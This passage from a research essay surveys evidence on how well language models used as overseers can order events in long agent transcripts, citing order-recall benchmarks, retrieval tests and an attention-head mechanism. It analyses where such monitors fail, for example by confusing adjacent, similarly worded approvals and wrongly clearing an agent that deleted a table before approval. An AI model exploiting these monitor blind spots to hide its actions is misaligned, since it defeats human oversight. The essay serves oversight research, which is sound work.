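Chowdhury's conclusion calls the effect a "structural inevitability" of deep transformers, but the same paper states that the bias may not be insurmountable. These claims are compatible only if they concern different things. The theory describes influence, which is how much the output would change if a given token changed slightly. Accuracy is whether the model gives the right answer. A model can answer correctly using a token with low average influence, provided that the token stands out when it is needed to answer the question.

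Softmax attention can pick out a single token in a very long input. A token whose match score is 14 higher than every other token's takes more than half of a head's attention even among a million tokens, because e¹⁴ is about 1.2 million. Chowdhury's formula leaves out such matches because no token stands out this much in an untrained model, but training consists largely of learning them.

The measurements are also evidence against the claim that the architecture forces a serious loss of accuracy in the middle of long inputs. GPT-3.5-Turbo went from 45.6% in its worst position to a perfect score when the question appeared at both the start and the end of the input, with the same architecture and weights. FILM-7B improved through training data alone. Li and colleagues found gaps of only two or three points in English in large models that still read from left to right.

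Most of these results come from short inputs, and the bias may return when the task gets harder. SAGE Celer 2.6 still loses a few percent in the centre of inputs above 100,000 tokens, and Zhang and colleagues report some very large drops. The most plausible reading is that transformers start with a bias towards the ends of the input, and that developers have largely trained it away for single facts in clean text. They may not have done so for long transcripts full of similar entries.

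### A missed event is not a misplaced one

All of these experiments measure whether a model finds or uses a fact, and none tests whether it knows the order of events. Missing a fact because of where it appears in the input is therefore different from getting the order wrong, even when both lead to the same wrong verdict.

Missing an event still lowers the share of event pairs that a model orders correctly. If an overseer misses step 9 of the twelve-step run and orders the other eleven correctly, it makes no ordering errors but gets only 55 of the 66 pairs right, or 83%.

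If a model finds each event 95% of the time and its misses are independent, it finds all of twelve events only 54% of the time and all of fifty about 8% of the time. A benchmark that scores whole sequences by exact match would then give the model a very low score even if it never put two events in the wrong order. Veseli and colleagues' paired questions separate finding information from reasoning about it, and the same design would work for testing event order.

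A perfect needle score shows only that a model can find a fact wherever it appears in the input. To determine which of two facts came first, the model also needs some internal signal of when each one appeared, and it can pass every needle test without one.

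## Judging which of two passages came first

Psychologists often test memory for order by presenting a sequence, waiting a while, and asking which of two items came earlier. *Assessing Episodic Memory in LLMs with Sequence Order Recall Tasks* (Pink, Vo and colleagues, 2024) adapts this method for language models in a test called the Sequence Order Recall Task. The model receives a text and then two short passages copied from it word for word, labelled A and B, and has to answer which appeared first, so guessing scores 50%.

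The question quotes both passages, so the test comes much closer than a needle test to measuring order alone. The correct answer always follows the order on the page, so a passage from a late chapter of a novel counts as late even if the chapter flashes back to the hero's childhood.

### Nine books and 155 readers

The 2024 dataset has about 36,000 pairs of passages from nine books, which are mostly novels but include a physics book and an essay on the English language. Pink and colleagues picked books that had only recently entered the public domain in the United States, to lower the odds that models had trained on them. The passages are 20 or 50 words long and come from excerpts of 250 to 20,000 words.

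A model can order some passages by common sense, without the book, since a murder usually precedes the arrest. The researchers therefore also asked the question without supplying any text. GPT-4 scored highest, at 57%, so a high score requires access to the book.

For comparison, the researchers recruited 155 members of the reading site Goodreads who had finished Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* in the previous 30 days. These readers correctly ordered 64% of the pairs of 50-word passages and 56% of the pairs of 20-word passages. They did best, at 76%, on 50-word passages more than 25,000 words apart.

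The open models failed when asked which passage came second or last, even with the text in the prompt, so all the reported results come from asking which came first. These questions are equivalent when there are only two passages, but a score on one wording evidently doesn't guarantee the same score on the other. Newer models may well not have this problem, but an overseer often needs to know which event came last.

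### Text in the window and text from training

When the text was in the context window, most models did well on short excerpts and much worse on long ones. These are the three models that Pink and colleagues tested on both lengths.

| Model | Excerpts of 250 to 2,500 words | Excerpts of 10,000 and 20,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x22B | 95% | 79% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 89% | 56% |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 85% | 65% |

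Model size made little difference on the shorter excerpts, where Llama 3 8B got 93% and the 70B version got 92%. The long excerpts fitted inside all three models' context windows, so the drop wasn't caused by text being cut off.

The results were very different when the model had seen the books only in training. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral-7B further on the full text of the books, then asked the question with no text in the prompt. The models became much better at predicting the words of the passages, but they were no better at ordering them than copies trained without the books. This shows that a model can learn what a text contains without learning to tell what came first. However, the training was light, at most five passes over 116 chunks of text, so the result doesn't prove that a model's weights can't store the order of a book.

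A model can retain some information about the order in which it saw its training data. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, trained Llama-3.2-1B on six sets of invented names, one set after another. A linear classifier fitted to the model's internal vectors could then tell names in the first set from names in the last with over 90% accuracy, though neighbouring sets were harder to separate. The model needed extra training to report which stage a name came from, after which it was right about 80% of the time on names left out of that extra training. The experiment tested the order of whole training stages, which is much coarser than the order of passages within a book.

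Retrieval, where a search system finds relevant snippets and puts only those in the prompt, is a common way to handle records that are too long to read whole. It did badly on this task, with 55 to 67% accuracy. The system in the 2024 tests sorted snippets by how closely they matched the question, so they were no longer in their original order. When it found the right snippets and they appeared in the same order as in the book, Llama 3 8B reached about 90%.

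A subtler kind of retrieval seems to fail for the same reason. Pink, Saxena and Toneva (2025), in *Evaluating Models of Naturalistic Episodic Memory*, tested Llama 3.1 8B with its ordinary attention and with EM-LLM, a replacement that splits a long text into episodes and has each layer look up a few of them. On a whole novel, the EM-LLM version judged order at chance, even when it had looked up the right episodes. It did about as well as ordinary attention when the relevant text was within its local window of 4,096 tokens. The stored episodes probably preserve what happened but no usable information about when. An overseer given a searchable memory instead of the full transcript could have the same problem.

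### A whole novel and the effect of distance

In the follow-up, *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (2026), Pink, Vo and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B and 70B the entire Christie novel, about 93,000 tokens. They first removed chapter numbers, dates and other markers of time. Then they asked which came first in each of 296 pairs of 50-word passages. They presented each pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities the model gave to the two answers, which cancels any general preference for answering "A". For comparison, 97 readers made 990 judgements of the same pairs.

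Both models were near chance on passages that lay close together and reached at least 70% accuracy on passages far apart. The human readers showed the same distance effect. The 8B model's accuracy didn't differ significantly from the readers' at any distance. The 70B model was significantly more accurate than the readers at one range, 16,000 to 24,000 words apart. With only 296 pairs spread across all distances, the study could easily have missed moderate differences.

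The models matched human readers, but they had the whole book in their context window, whereas the readers had finished it days earlier and answered from memory. An overseer has the transcript in front of it, so the relevant comparison is a person with the book open, who could get every pair right by leafing through it.

A model could in principle solve the task by following the plot. To test this, Pink and colleagues cut the novel into blocks of four sentences, shuffled the blocks, which destroyed almost all of the story, and asked about 600 new pairs in each of four shuffled versions. Accuracy stayed about the same, with no statistically significant change for either model at any distance, and the distance effect remained. The shuffled versions also address the concern that the models had trained on the novel, because no training data would have contained those orderings. The results suggest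 that the models had some record of where each passage stood and weren't relying mainly on plot.

Other studies have also found the distance effect. In *Burn After Reading* (2025), a benchmark of order in sequences of pictures, nearly all models got better at ordering two events as the gap between them grew from one picture to four. When GPT-4.1 sorts historical events from memory, it does as well or better when the events are about a century or more apart than when they are closer together. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* describes the model's timelines as "globally broadly right but locally brittle", which would also fit the Llama models' results on the novel quite well.

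### A time signal and the head that brings it back

Rotary position encoding can't directly supply a record of when a passage occurred. Pink and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that it acts only on queries and keys, so it can influence which tokens an attention head draws on but adds no position information to the values that the head passes along. A model can therefore get the time of a passage by attending back to it only if the values already contain information about time.

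The 2026 study went looking for it. A transformer keeps the values it computed for every token it has read. When the question repeats a passage, some heads attend back to the place where the passage first stood, and their output is a mixture of the values stored there. The researchers measured each head twice, once for the stored values of a passage and once for the head's output when the passage appeared again in the question, averaging over the tokens of the passage each time. They then looked for a direction in these vectors that tracked position:

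1. They gave the model 60,000 random English nouns and cut the list into 1,200 passages of 50 words.
2. For each head, they found the first principal component, the single direction along which the vectors of the passages differed most. Random nouns have no plot, topic or style that develops, so position is about the only thing that changes steadily from one passage to the next.
3. They chose the sign of the direction so that later passages scored higher.
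4. They kept the direction fixed and used it to score passages from five other texts: the four shuffled novels and a transcript of a sitting of the House of Commons. Sorting the passages by score gave a predicted order, which they compared with the true one using Kendall's tau.

A head counted as retrieving time information only if the same direction gave the right order in both the stored values and the output at question time. This excludes heads that only pass on a signal an earlier layer retrieved. One head in each model stood far above the rest, head 11 in layer 8 of the 8B model and head 21 in layer 14 of the 70B model. When a passage reappeared in the question, the 8B model's head put 64% of its attention on the passage's original location, and the 70B model's head put 39% there. Each head therefore finds the earlier passage and copies out, among other things, a number that is larger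 the later the passage appeared in the text. Pink and colleagues call this temporal reinstatement.

A direction that tracks position might still play no part in the answer. To check, they changed the signal while the model was answering. Let o be the head's output at a token of one of the quoted passages, and w the time direction, with length 1. The size of the time signal is the dot product o·w, and the researchers replaced o with

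o′ = o + (α − 1)(o·w)w

α scales the time signal. A value of 1 leaves it unchanged, 0 removes it without changing the rest of the output, and 1.75 makes it 75% stronger. The scaling was applied only in this one head and only at the quoted passages, so it did not affect how the model read the novel.

Removing the signal cut accuracy by 10 to 15% in both models, which left the average over all distances near chance. The researchers then removed the main direction of every other head in the 8B model and found no other head that the task depended on in this way. In the 70B model they tried 180 heads, and removing the main direction from some of the others raised accuracy, which suggests that a larger model has other signals that interfere. Amplifying the signal in the 8B model by setting α to 1.75 improved accuracy by up to 9%.

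This is unusually good evidence for a mechanism. The direction came from random nouns, but it also predicted order in a novel and in a parliamentary debate, and changing it moved the answers both down and up.

They also tested whether the time signal comes only from rotary encoding. When they switched rotary encoding off in the 8B model and fed it random sequences of 94,000 tokens, the signal was stronger than before. Its direction in the key head stayed close to the original, with a cosine similarity of 0.69 (1 means the same direction and 0 an unrelated one). A copy of the model with random weights had little of the signal with or without rotary encoding, so the model must have acquired it in training. Absolute position information fades after about 25 tokens in some small models, as noted earlier, but at least one trained model keeps rough position information across a whole book.

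The experiment can't show whether the model would still answer correctly without rotary encoding. Removing it distorts the model's output so badly that the researchers didn't try to measure accuracy.

The mechanism may be fairly common. Mistral-7B v0.2 and Qwen2.5-7B each have one head that stands out in the same way, on inputs of about 8,000 tokens. Removing the head's contribution lowered accuracy from 60% to 50% in Mistral and from 65% to 60% in Qwen. In a small experiment, Llama 3.1 8B had to order four passages instead of two. Removing the head cut tau from 0.31 to 0.11 in a 25,000-word text, but only from 0.63 to 0.54 in a 500-word text. The model seems to have other ways of keeping order in a short text and to rely on this one crude signal in a long one.

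### Why neighbours are hard to tell apart

A single noisy number is enough to produce a distance effect. Suppose the signal rises steadily through the text, and the model's reading of it for each passage is off by a random amount with standard deviation σ. If the two errors are independent and normally distributed, and the true signals differ by g, the model picks the right order with probability

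P(correct) = Φ(g / (σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now fix σ so that the model is right 70% of the time on passages 35,000 words apart, half the length of the novel. At 3,500 words the formula gives 52%, and at 350 words it gives 50.2%. This is an illustration and not a fit to the data, but it shows how a model can know roughly where everything happened and still be reduced to guessing about neighbours.

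Closeness alone can't explain the difficulty. In the 250-word excerpts tested in 2024, no two passages started more than about 200 words apart, and the best models got around 95% right. For passages that close together in a full novel, accuracy was near chance. The difficulty therefore comes from combining a small gap with a long text, so the same two events may be easy to order in a short extract and very hard to order in the complete record.

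Other experiments have found that models are similarly imprecise about the positions of items in a list. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied nine models on texts such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", followed by a question about who loves pie. The accepted account was that the model identifies the position of the matching clause, here the second, and retrieves the answer from there. The researchers copied the model's internal state from one list into another, arranged so that using the position would give one answer and using the words another. With 20 clauses, position controlled the answer at the beginning and end of the list, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20% of one small Gemma model's answers. Many of the remaining answers came from clauses near the intended position. The models compensated by also using the words themselves, which works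 as long as the words are distinctive.

*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) found similar crowding with a different method. Zhou gave models lists in which, for example, Alice eats an apple and Bob eats a pear, recorded how a model's internal state changes when the question switches from Alice to Bob, and averaged the change over many lists. Adding this average to the state in a new list, while the question still asked about the first person, could make the model answer with the second person's food. Across all switches among four facts, this worked 84% of the time in Qwen2.5-7B, 54% in Gemma-3-4B and 36% in Llama 3.1 8B, while random changes of the same size almost never worked. These models therefore find a stated fact partly by its place in the sequence, which serves as an internal address. The change depends on how many facts come before, not how many tokens, which is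 encouraging because steps vary so much in length. But the addresses of later facts lie closer together than those of early ones. Zhou also shows that, under random noise with standard deviation σ, the chance of reaching the right fact is at most Φ(d/2σ), where d is the distance to the nearest other address, so a model is more likely to mix up facts whose addresses are close together. The lists are very short, so these results support the general idea but don't measure how models handle long texts.

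### What follows for transcripts

Everything in this part is inference, because the Sequence Order Recall Task has only been run on prose and random words. Judging an agent's conduct often depends on the order of adjacent events, such as steps 8 and 9 and steps 10 and 11 in the twelve-step run. If the distance effect carries over, an overseer reading a long transcript would be close to guessing on these pairs, even though it would be good at ordering distant events whose order nobody disputes, such as the instructions and the final report.

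Similar wording could make this worse, because the time-signal head returns a weighted average over the entries it attends to. Suppose the question is about the approval for table B at step 11, but the head splits its attention evenly between that entry and the nearly identical approval for table A at step 5. If the signal grows linearly with the step number, the average corresponds to step 8. Table B was deleted at step 10, so its approval would seem to have come before the deletion, and the overseer would wrongly clear the agent.

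Nobody has shown that this happens, but models do mix up episodes that share material. In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) hid five short episodes in random text. Each episode had its own opening token and ending, but all five shared the same middle token. Given the first two tokens of one episode, most of the seven models tested ranked the right ending highest but also gave some probability to the other episodes' endings, apparently because of the shared token.

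Real overseers would probably do better than the Llama models did on the novel. Transcripts usually have step numbers or times, and the 2026 study deliberately removed such clues. A tool result also follows its call, and this structure, which a shuffled novel lacks, rules out many wrong orders. Finally, the Llama models had to answer immediately, without written reasoning. A model that can write before it answers could find each passage, note the surrounding text, and work out the order from that.

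The other big limit is the age of the models. The main results come from two open models released in 2024, on essentially one task, and nobody seems to have published results on it for a newer model. Models' trouble using information in the middle of a long context has shrunk a lot since 2023, so I'd guess that the distance effect is also smaller in current frontier models.

The nearest evidence on newer models comes from a different task. *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 360 short narratives, with a median of 241 words and 17 events. For every pair of events, the models had to choose one of 13 time relations, such as "before", "during" and "overlaps". DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did best. It was right on 75.3% of the pairs it answered, compared with 59.4% for always answering "before" on those same pairs. GPT-6-Luna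 got 72.8%, while Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite and Qwen3.7-Flash did worse than always answering "before". All four of these models had a medium reasoning budget. DeepSeek's accuracy fell from 82.3% in stories with 8 to 15 events to 68.6% in those with more than 40.

These scores aren't comparable with the ones for the novel, because the task has 13 possible answers and concerns the order of events in the story, not on the page. None of the four models is its developer's strongest. The models failed most on flashbacks, where both the narrative and the list of events in the prompt put the later event first. An overseer faces the same situation when a log entry arrives late, for example because an approval sat in a queue, so that the order of entries in the log differs from the order in which the events happened.

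## Putting many events in order

Each question in the Sequence Order Recall Task requires only one comparison, but an overseer usually has to make several. To check the agent's report in the twelve-step run, it has to put two approvals, two deletions, a test result and an edit in order. A real run can contain hundreds of such events.

### Counting identical items

The simplest step beyond ordering pairs of events is counting. *Michelangelo*, a 2024 benchmark by Vodrahalli and colleagues, introduced the multi-round co-reference resolution (MRCR) task. The model reads a long conversation in which a user makes the same request several times and gets a different answer each time. It then has to reproduce a particular one of those answers, as in "Return the 2nd poem about tapirs", an example from LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* page. OpenAI's version has up to eight identical requests. *HELM Long Context*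 (Mai and Attia, 2025) uses OpenAI's version as one of five tasks in Stanford's leaderboard of long-context models.

Every poem is about tapirs, so a model that recognises all of them must still identify which came second. Missing a poem also matters more than in an ordinary needle test, because a model that misses the first poem will return the third instead of the second.

Suppose a model detects each item with 95% probability, independently, and finds the n-th item by counting from the start. It returns the right item only if it has detected all of the first n, which has probability 0.95ⁿ. Its accuracy would average about 80% over the first eight positions, and every error would come from missing an item rather than from putting detected items in the wrong order.

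Scores rose quickly in 2026. GPT-5.5 scored 74.0% with eight items in inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens, about twice GPT-5.4's score, according to the software vendor CodingFleet. Willison reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September, scored 96.3% at that length and 100% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens. Newer models aren't always better, though. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 32.2%, less than half of Opus 4.6's score at a million tokens.

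At least one model can therefore count eight identical items in a very long record with almost no errors, which is strong evidence against the claim that transformers can't keep track of order in long inputs. However, eight items spread evenly over 500,000 tokens are about 55,000 tokens apart, whereas the events that matter in the twelve-step run are next to each other. Even the 2024 Llama models did fairly well on distant passages.

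### Dated items scattered through a long text

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential-NIAH*, built a test that asks for a whole list. Each question has between 3 and 15 items. The researchers shuffled them and inserted them at random places in a real English or Chinese text of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. The items come from three sources:

- invented diary entries, each with a person, a date and an activity
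- real dated events between two parties, such as two countries that first cooperate and later fight
- steps with a logical order, such as how to rescue burnt rice

The model can't rely on the order of entries on the page, so it has to find every entry, read its date and sort them. In one example, the diary entries for 15, 12 and 4 August appear in that order, and the dates are in several formats. An overseer has much the same task when it combines logs from several machines.

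Gemini 1.5 Pro did best of the seven models tested, answering 63.5% of 2,000 questions entirely correctly. Qwen2.5-72B got 50%, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did worst. Every model did worse on questions with more items. Most also did worse on longer texts, although Gemini and Qwen2.5 stayed fairly steady. Most models did better on logical steps than on dates, perhaps because they could work out part of the answer from general knowledge.

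A model can score 63.5% and still handle most individual items correctly. On a list of eight items, it would reach that score by handling each item correctly 94.5% of the time, if its errors were independent.

Those errors needn't be order errors, either, because the main results count an answer as wrong whether it leaves an item out, adds a false one or puts two in the wrong order. Yu and colleagues also included some questions that don't ask for a particular order, and a shuffled answer to one of those counts as right. The language model they trained to do the grading judged 99.49% of 1,960 constructed answers correctly, compared with 96.07% for GPT-4o. All of the trained grader's mistakes were on answers with the right items in shuffled order, where it sometimes misjudged whether the question required an order.

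An experiment on 200 of the questions may help explain the errors. Yu and colleagues made three altered copies of the text for each of several kinds of change. Their published averages include the original text, and removing it gives these percentages of correct answers.

| Version of the text | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.5 | 51.5 | 38.0 |
| Same items in a new order | 64.7 | 46.8 | 43.3 |
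| One or two decoys added | 51.0 | 40.2 | 27.2 |

A decoy closely resembles one of the real items but isn't a valid answer. Adding one or two decoys lowered each model's score by about 11 points, even though the order of the valid items didn't change, so choosing the right items is evidently a large part of the difficulty. The results from reordering the items are less informative, because the items were already in a random order and another random order is no harder.

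Individual answers in the experiment were also unstable. Moving each item by at most two sentences hardly changed Gemini's average, but on 43.5% of the questions, its answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right on at least one of the three altered copies. A single correct timeline from a model of that generation was therefore weak evidence that the model would correctly order the events in a slightly different version of the same record.

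All seven models date from 2024 or 2025, so the scores are out of date as a measure of what the best models can do.

### Sorting events the model already knows

Two researchers at Berkeley and Columbia studied how models sort events without having to search for them, using facts the models had learned in training. They were interested in finance, where people who test a model's forecasts on past data sometimes tell it to ignore everything after a certain date. This only works if the model knows the order of events.

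*Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* first asked GPT-4.1 for the year of each event in a large collection from the twentieth century, and kept only events the model dated correctly, one for each year. The paper then gave the model shuffled lists of events chosen at random from this set, with 20 lists of each length.

| Events in the list | Exact match | Kendall's tau | Swaps needed to repair the answer |
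|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 5 | 45% | 0.88 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.88 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 0% | 0.87 | 8.0 |
| 50 | 0% | 0.81 | 37.4 |
| 100 | 0% | 0.66 | 90.0 |

Tau is practically the same for 5, 10 and 20 events. GPT-4.1 put about 94% of pairs in the right order at each length, but exact match fell from 45% to zero over that range. The model got clearly worse at ordering individual pairs only on the longest lists, with about 90% right among 50 events and 83% among 100. The perfect score on lists of two doesn't prove that pairs are easier to order on their own, because a model with 94% accuracy would get 20 out of 20 right about 29% of the time.

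The researchers repeated the test with 43 US presidents, leaving out Grover Cleveland and Donald Trump because they served non-consecutive terms. When GPT-4.1 sorted all 43, it put the names in perfect order, with a tau of 1.000, but its exact match was zero. In 95% of the trials it added presidents who weren't on the list, who could only have been Cleveland or Trump. On random selections of 25, tau was lower, at 0.93. The model was apparently better at reciting the sequence it knew than at sorting part of it.

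Selecting the right items was even harder when the model had only a description of them. GPT-4.1 was asked to pick out the presidents born in Ohio or Virginia and then sort them. It picked the wrong set in all 100 trials, each time including James Buchanan and Millard Fillmore, who were born in neither state. A request such as "list the approvals in order" also requires selecting and then sorting, so a model can fail by selecting the wrong events before it sorts anything.

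Written reasoning removed nearly all the errors in ordering the presidents. GPT-5 with a medium or high reasoning budget sorted every list perfectly, at every length up to 43. So did Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a reasoning budget of up to 5,000 tokens. GPT-5 on its low setting got one list of 25 wrong. On its minimal setting it performed like GPT-4.1, with a tau of at least 0.94 and an exact-match rate that fell sharply as lists grew. Claude without reasoning was no more reliable than GPT-4.1.

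An excerpt from Claude's reasoning suggests why. Claude wrote out the presidents' terms, marked the names that weren't on the list, and then put the rest in order. Sorting is mechanical once each name has a date beside it, but a model that must answer immediately has to get the whole order right as it writes. The same budget also helped with selection, and GPT-5 selected and sorted perfectly with medium or high reasoning.

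This test measures recall and sorting, not the ability to read a long record. The prompt is short, the model can recall the dates, and the perfect scores come from one of the most familiar sequences in its training data. In a transcript, the model has to find the events and work out when each one happened before it can sort them. Sorting is probably also easy there for a reasoning model once it has written down a reliable date or step number for each event.

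### How small errors ruin a long timeline

GPT-4.1's combination of a high tau and a very low exact match is mostly the arithmetic already seen with 98% accuracy on neighbours. A sequence of n events has n − 1 links between neighbours, so if a model gets each link right with probability p, and its errors are independent, then

P(whole sequence right) = pⁿ⁻¹

At 95% per link, ten events come out entirely right 63% of the time and fifty events only 8%.

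| Accuracy per link | 10 events | 50 events | 200 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 63% | 8% | less than 0.01% |
| 99% | 91% | 61% | 14% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

A model would need to order each pair of neighbouring events with about 99.95% accuracy to put 200 events in the correct order nine times out of ten. Runs with 200 tool calls aren't unusual, so even a model that almost never confuses two neighbouring events may rarely produce a perfect timeline of one.

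The formula can also be used to estimate accuracy per link from exact match. GPT-4.1's exact match of 45% on five events implies about 82% accuracy per link, and its 10% on ten events implies about 77%. Both are far below its 94% accuracy on all pairs, as one would expect if neighbours are the hardest pairs to order, as they were for the Llama models reading a novel. A model with a tau of 0.88 can therefore still reverse about one pair of neighbours in five.

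The table's weak assumption is that errors are independent. A model may lose track of the order in one difficult stretch and make several mistakes there, or make most of its mistakes on a few confusing records. When errors cluster like this, more timelines are perfect at the same overall error rate. For example, if a model gets every link wrong in 5% of records and none wrong in the rest, 95% of its timelines are perfect at any length. The table's figures are therefore closer to a pessimistic estimate than to a forecast.

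An overseer's verdict rarely depends on every link between consecutive events. If it depends on two, a model with 95% accuracy per link gets both right about 90% of the time. Errors are a bigger risk when the overseer writes out a timeline and judges from that alone. With fifty events and the same accuracy, two or three of the 49 links will be wrong on average, and a reader of the timeline can't tell which ones.

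### Conversations of up to ten million tokens

The longest published test of event order is part of BEAM, a benchmark of conversational memory from *Beyond a Million Tokens* (Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues, 2025). BEAM has 100 conversations between a user and an assistant, each 100,000 to 10 million tokens long, and 2,000 questions that test ten abilities. Language models wrote the conversations from plans with a storyline and dates. Each conversation has two event-ordering questions, which ask for the order in which certain topics came up.

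These are the scores of models that received the conversation itself, without a search system.

| Conversation length | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens | 0.192 | 0.190 | 0.181 | 0.181 |
| 500,000 | 0.185 | 0.209 | 0.215 | 0.188 |
| 1 million | 0.183 | 0.214 | 0.190 | 0.191 |
| 10 million | 0.180 | 0.190 | 0.220 | 0.215 |

All sixteen scores lie between 0.18 and 0.22, but this doesn't establish that models are bad at ordering events or that length makes no difference. None of the models could take in the 10 million tokens tested in the bottom row, so Tavakoli and colleagues gave each one only the most recent part that fitted. The models with million-token windows saw at most about a tenth of the conversation. Llama 4 Maverick's score for recalling facts fell from 0.489 at a million tokens to 0.075 at 10 million, while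 its event-ordering score barely changed. The event-ordering score can't be measuring much about how models read the conversation if it hardly changes when nine-tenths of the text is missing.

The likely explanation lies in the scoring. A second language model first decides which items in the answer match which events in the reference list. The score is then Kendall's tau-b, a version of tau that allows for ties:

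τ_b = (C − D) / √((P − T₁)(P − T₂))

C and D again count the pairs in the right and wrong order, P is the total number of pairs, and T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of tied pairs in the two lists. An event that appears in only one list goes to the bottom of the other, so a missing event affects the score as a misplaced one would.

Accounts of the final step differ. Tavakoli and colleagues describe plain tau-b, which runs from −1 to 1. Kim (2026) reports in *Wontopos Tablet 2* that the benchmark's code rescales tau-b to run from 0 to 1. In *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) multiply the rescaled value by F1, which is high only if the answer names most of the reference events and few others.

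The choice of method changes what a score of 0.2 means. Suppose the reference and the answer have ten items each, and the matched events are in perfect order. Suppose also that the unmatched events are spread evenly through their own list and tie for last place in the other. The three methods then give these scores.

| Events matched, out of ten | Tau-b | Normalised tau-b | Normalised tau-b × F1 |
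|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.69 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| 1 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 3 | −0.40 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 5 | −0.16 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 7 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| 9 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A score of 0.2 could come from an answer with about seven matched events, five, or only one, with no two matched events in the wrong order. The middle column fits the published scores best. It has a floor of about 0.16, the score for an answer with no matches, and scores slightly above that floor would stay flat however much of the conversation the model could see. If this is right, BEAM's flat scores are evidence that the answers hardly ever matched the reference list, and they show almost nothing about whether the models knew the order.

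The models are also small or old by current standards, and each length has few questions, with only 40 at 100,000 tokens. Tavakoli and colleagues' memory system, LIGHT, gives the model retrieved passages, recent turns and running notes. It raised the average score across all ten abilities, but event-ordering scores stayed between 0.17 and 0.24.

### What later users of BEAM found

A much stronger model got almost the same score. Kim, whose company sells a memory engine, had Claude Opus 5 answer the questions about the million-token conversations at its highest reasoning setting. For each question, the model read about 2,500 tokens of retrieved memories instead of the whole conversation. It scored 67.5% overall and 23.6% on event ordering, by far its worst category.

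Kim blames a mismatch in the level of detail. The reference answer for one question lists ten broad topics, such as integrating a translation service and handling its errors, while Opus 5 listed ten individual events with dates. Both lists were in chronological order, but the matching model didn't match the events to the topics, so the score was lower than that of a random ordering. Kim chose not to have the answers rewritten to suit the reference, because the question asks only for ten items and doesn't specify what kind.

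An early mistake of Kim's supports the explanation, although a vendor has an interest in explaining away a bad score. Kim first scored these questions like the rest of the benchmark, with a judge that checks the answer against a list of required points and ignores their order. That raised the overall score by about four points. Event ordering makes up a tenth of the questions, so its own score must have been about 40 points higher, near 64% rather than the 24% given by the official method. The judge therefore found most of the required content in the same answers.

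Zhou and colleagues, at the University of Queensland, fixed the matching step. The original code compares each line of the answer with each reference event separately and accepts the first match. Zhou's team instead showed a judge both lists together and asked for a one-to-one pairing. They also ran an experiment that nearly separates finding events from ordering them, using the 100,000-token conversations and a fairly small model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. In one condition, the model received passages picked by a search system, up to 1,000 tokens in total. In the other, it received exactly the turns that the benchmark's annotations mark as supporting the answer.

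With the search system, the model scored 36% on event ordering, and the best of six more elaborate memory systems got 37%. When given the right turns, the model scored 68% to 75%, depending on whether it saw the user's turns, all turns, or pairs of turns. Much of the loss therefore came from the model not seeing the events. Some of the gap may be due to the 1,000-token limit, which applied only to the search condition, because a broad question about ten topics can easily need more text than that.

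Missing events could also account for most of the remaining loss. On Zhou and colleagues' scale, an answer with nine of ten events in perfect order scores about 0.74, because the missing event lowers both the tau-b and the F1. A model could therefore score 68 to 75% either by leaving out about one event per answer and making no order errors, or by finding every event and misplacing a few.

The supplied turns also included their session dates where the data had them, so the model could often read the order from the dates. Even so, these results suggest that a small model without a reasoning budget can put a handful of events in roughly the right order when it is given those events. An overseer with a long transcript will have to find the events itself first.

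## Telling the latest value from earlier ones

An overseer needs only the latest value to know whether the tests pass, what a setting is or which instruction applies. But an agent may edit the same file thirty times and rerun the same tests after most of the edits, so the overseer has to pick the right entry out of dozens with almost the same wording.

Psychologists have long studied this problem in human memory and distinguish two kinds of interference. In proactive interference, old material disrupts recall of new material, and the typical result is a stale value, as when someone who has changed their phone number keeps giving the old one. Retroactive interference is the reverse, as when the person learns the new number and can no longer recall the previous one.

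### A stream of changing values

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, turned a classic memory experiment into a test for language models. The model reads a stream in which a fixed set of keys keeps receiving new values, and then has to give the current value of each key. Here is an invented miniature with three keys:

> bird: heron; metal: zinc; bird: wren; fruit: plum; metal: tin; fruit: fig; bird: owl; fruit: pear; metal: iron

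The right answers are owl, iron and pear, and "tin" would be a stale value. The full test had up to 46 keys with 3 to 400 values each, for a total of up to 18,400 pairs. The prompt named the keys both before and after the stream.

Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates, so each doubling lowered it by about the same number of percentage points. Medium-sized models began with perfect scores, and all but one had dropped to 0% at 400 updates per key. The largest models kept fairly high accuracy. When the updates came in a strict sequence instead of a random mix, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to a threshold that varied by model, then collapsed.

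Across 30 models, larger ones resisted interference better (p = 0.005), but context window length had no detectable effect (p = 0.89). Size and window length together explained only 26% of the differences between models.

Longer streams also make longer inputs, so Wang and Sun ran a version that kept the stream and input length fixed and varied how many keys the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when asked for two keys and less than 5% right when asked for all 46. This suggests that an overseer is much safer asking for one current value at a time than for a complete status report.

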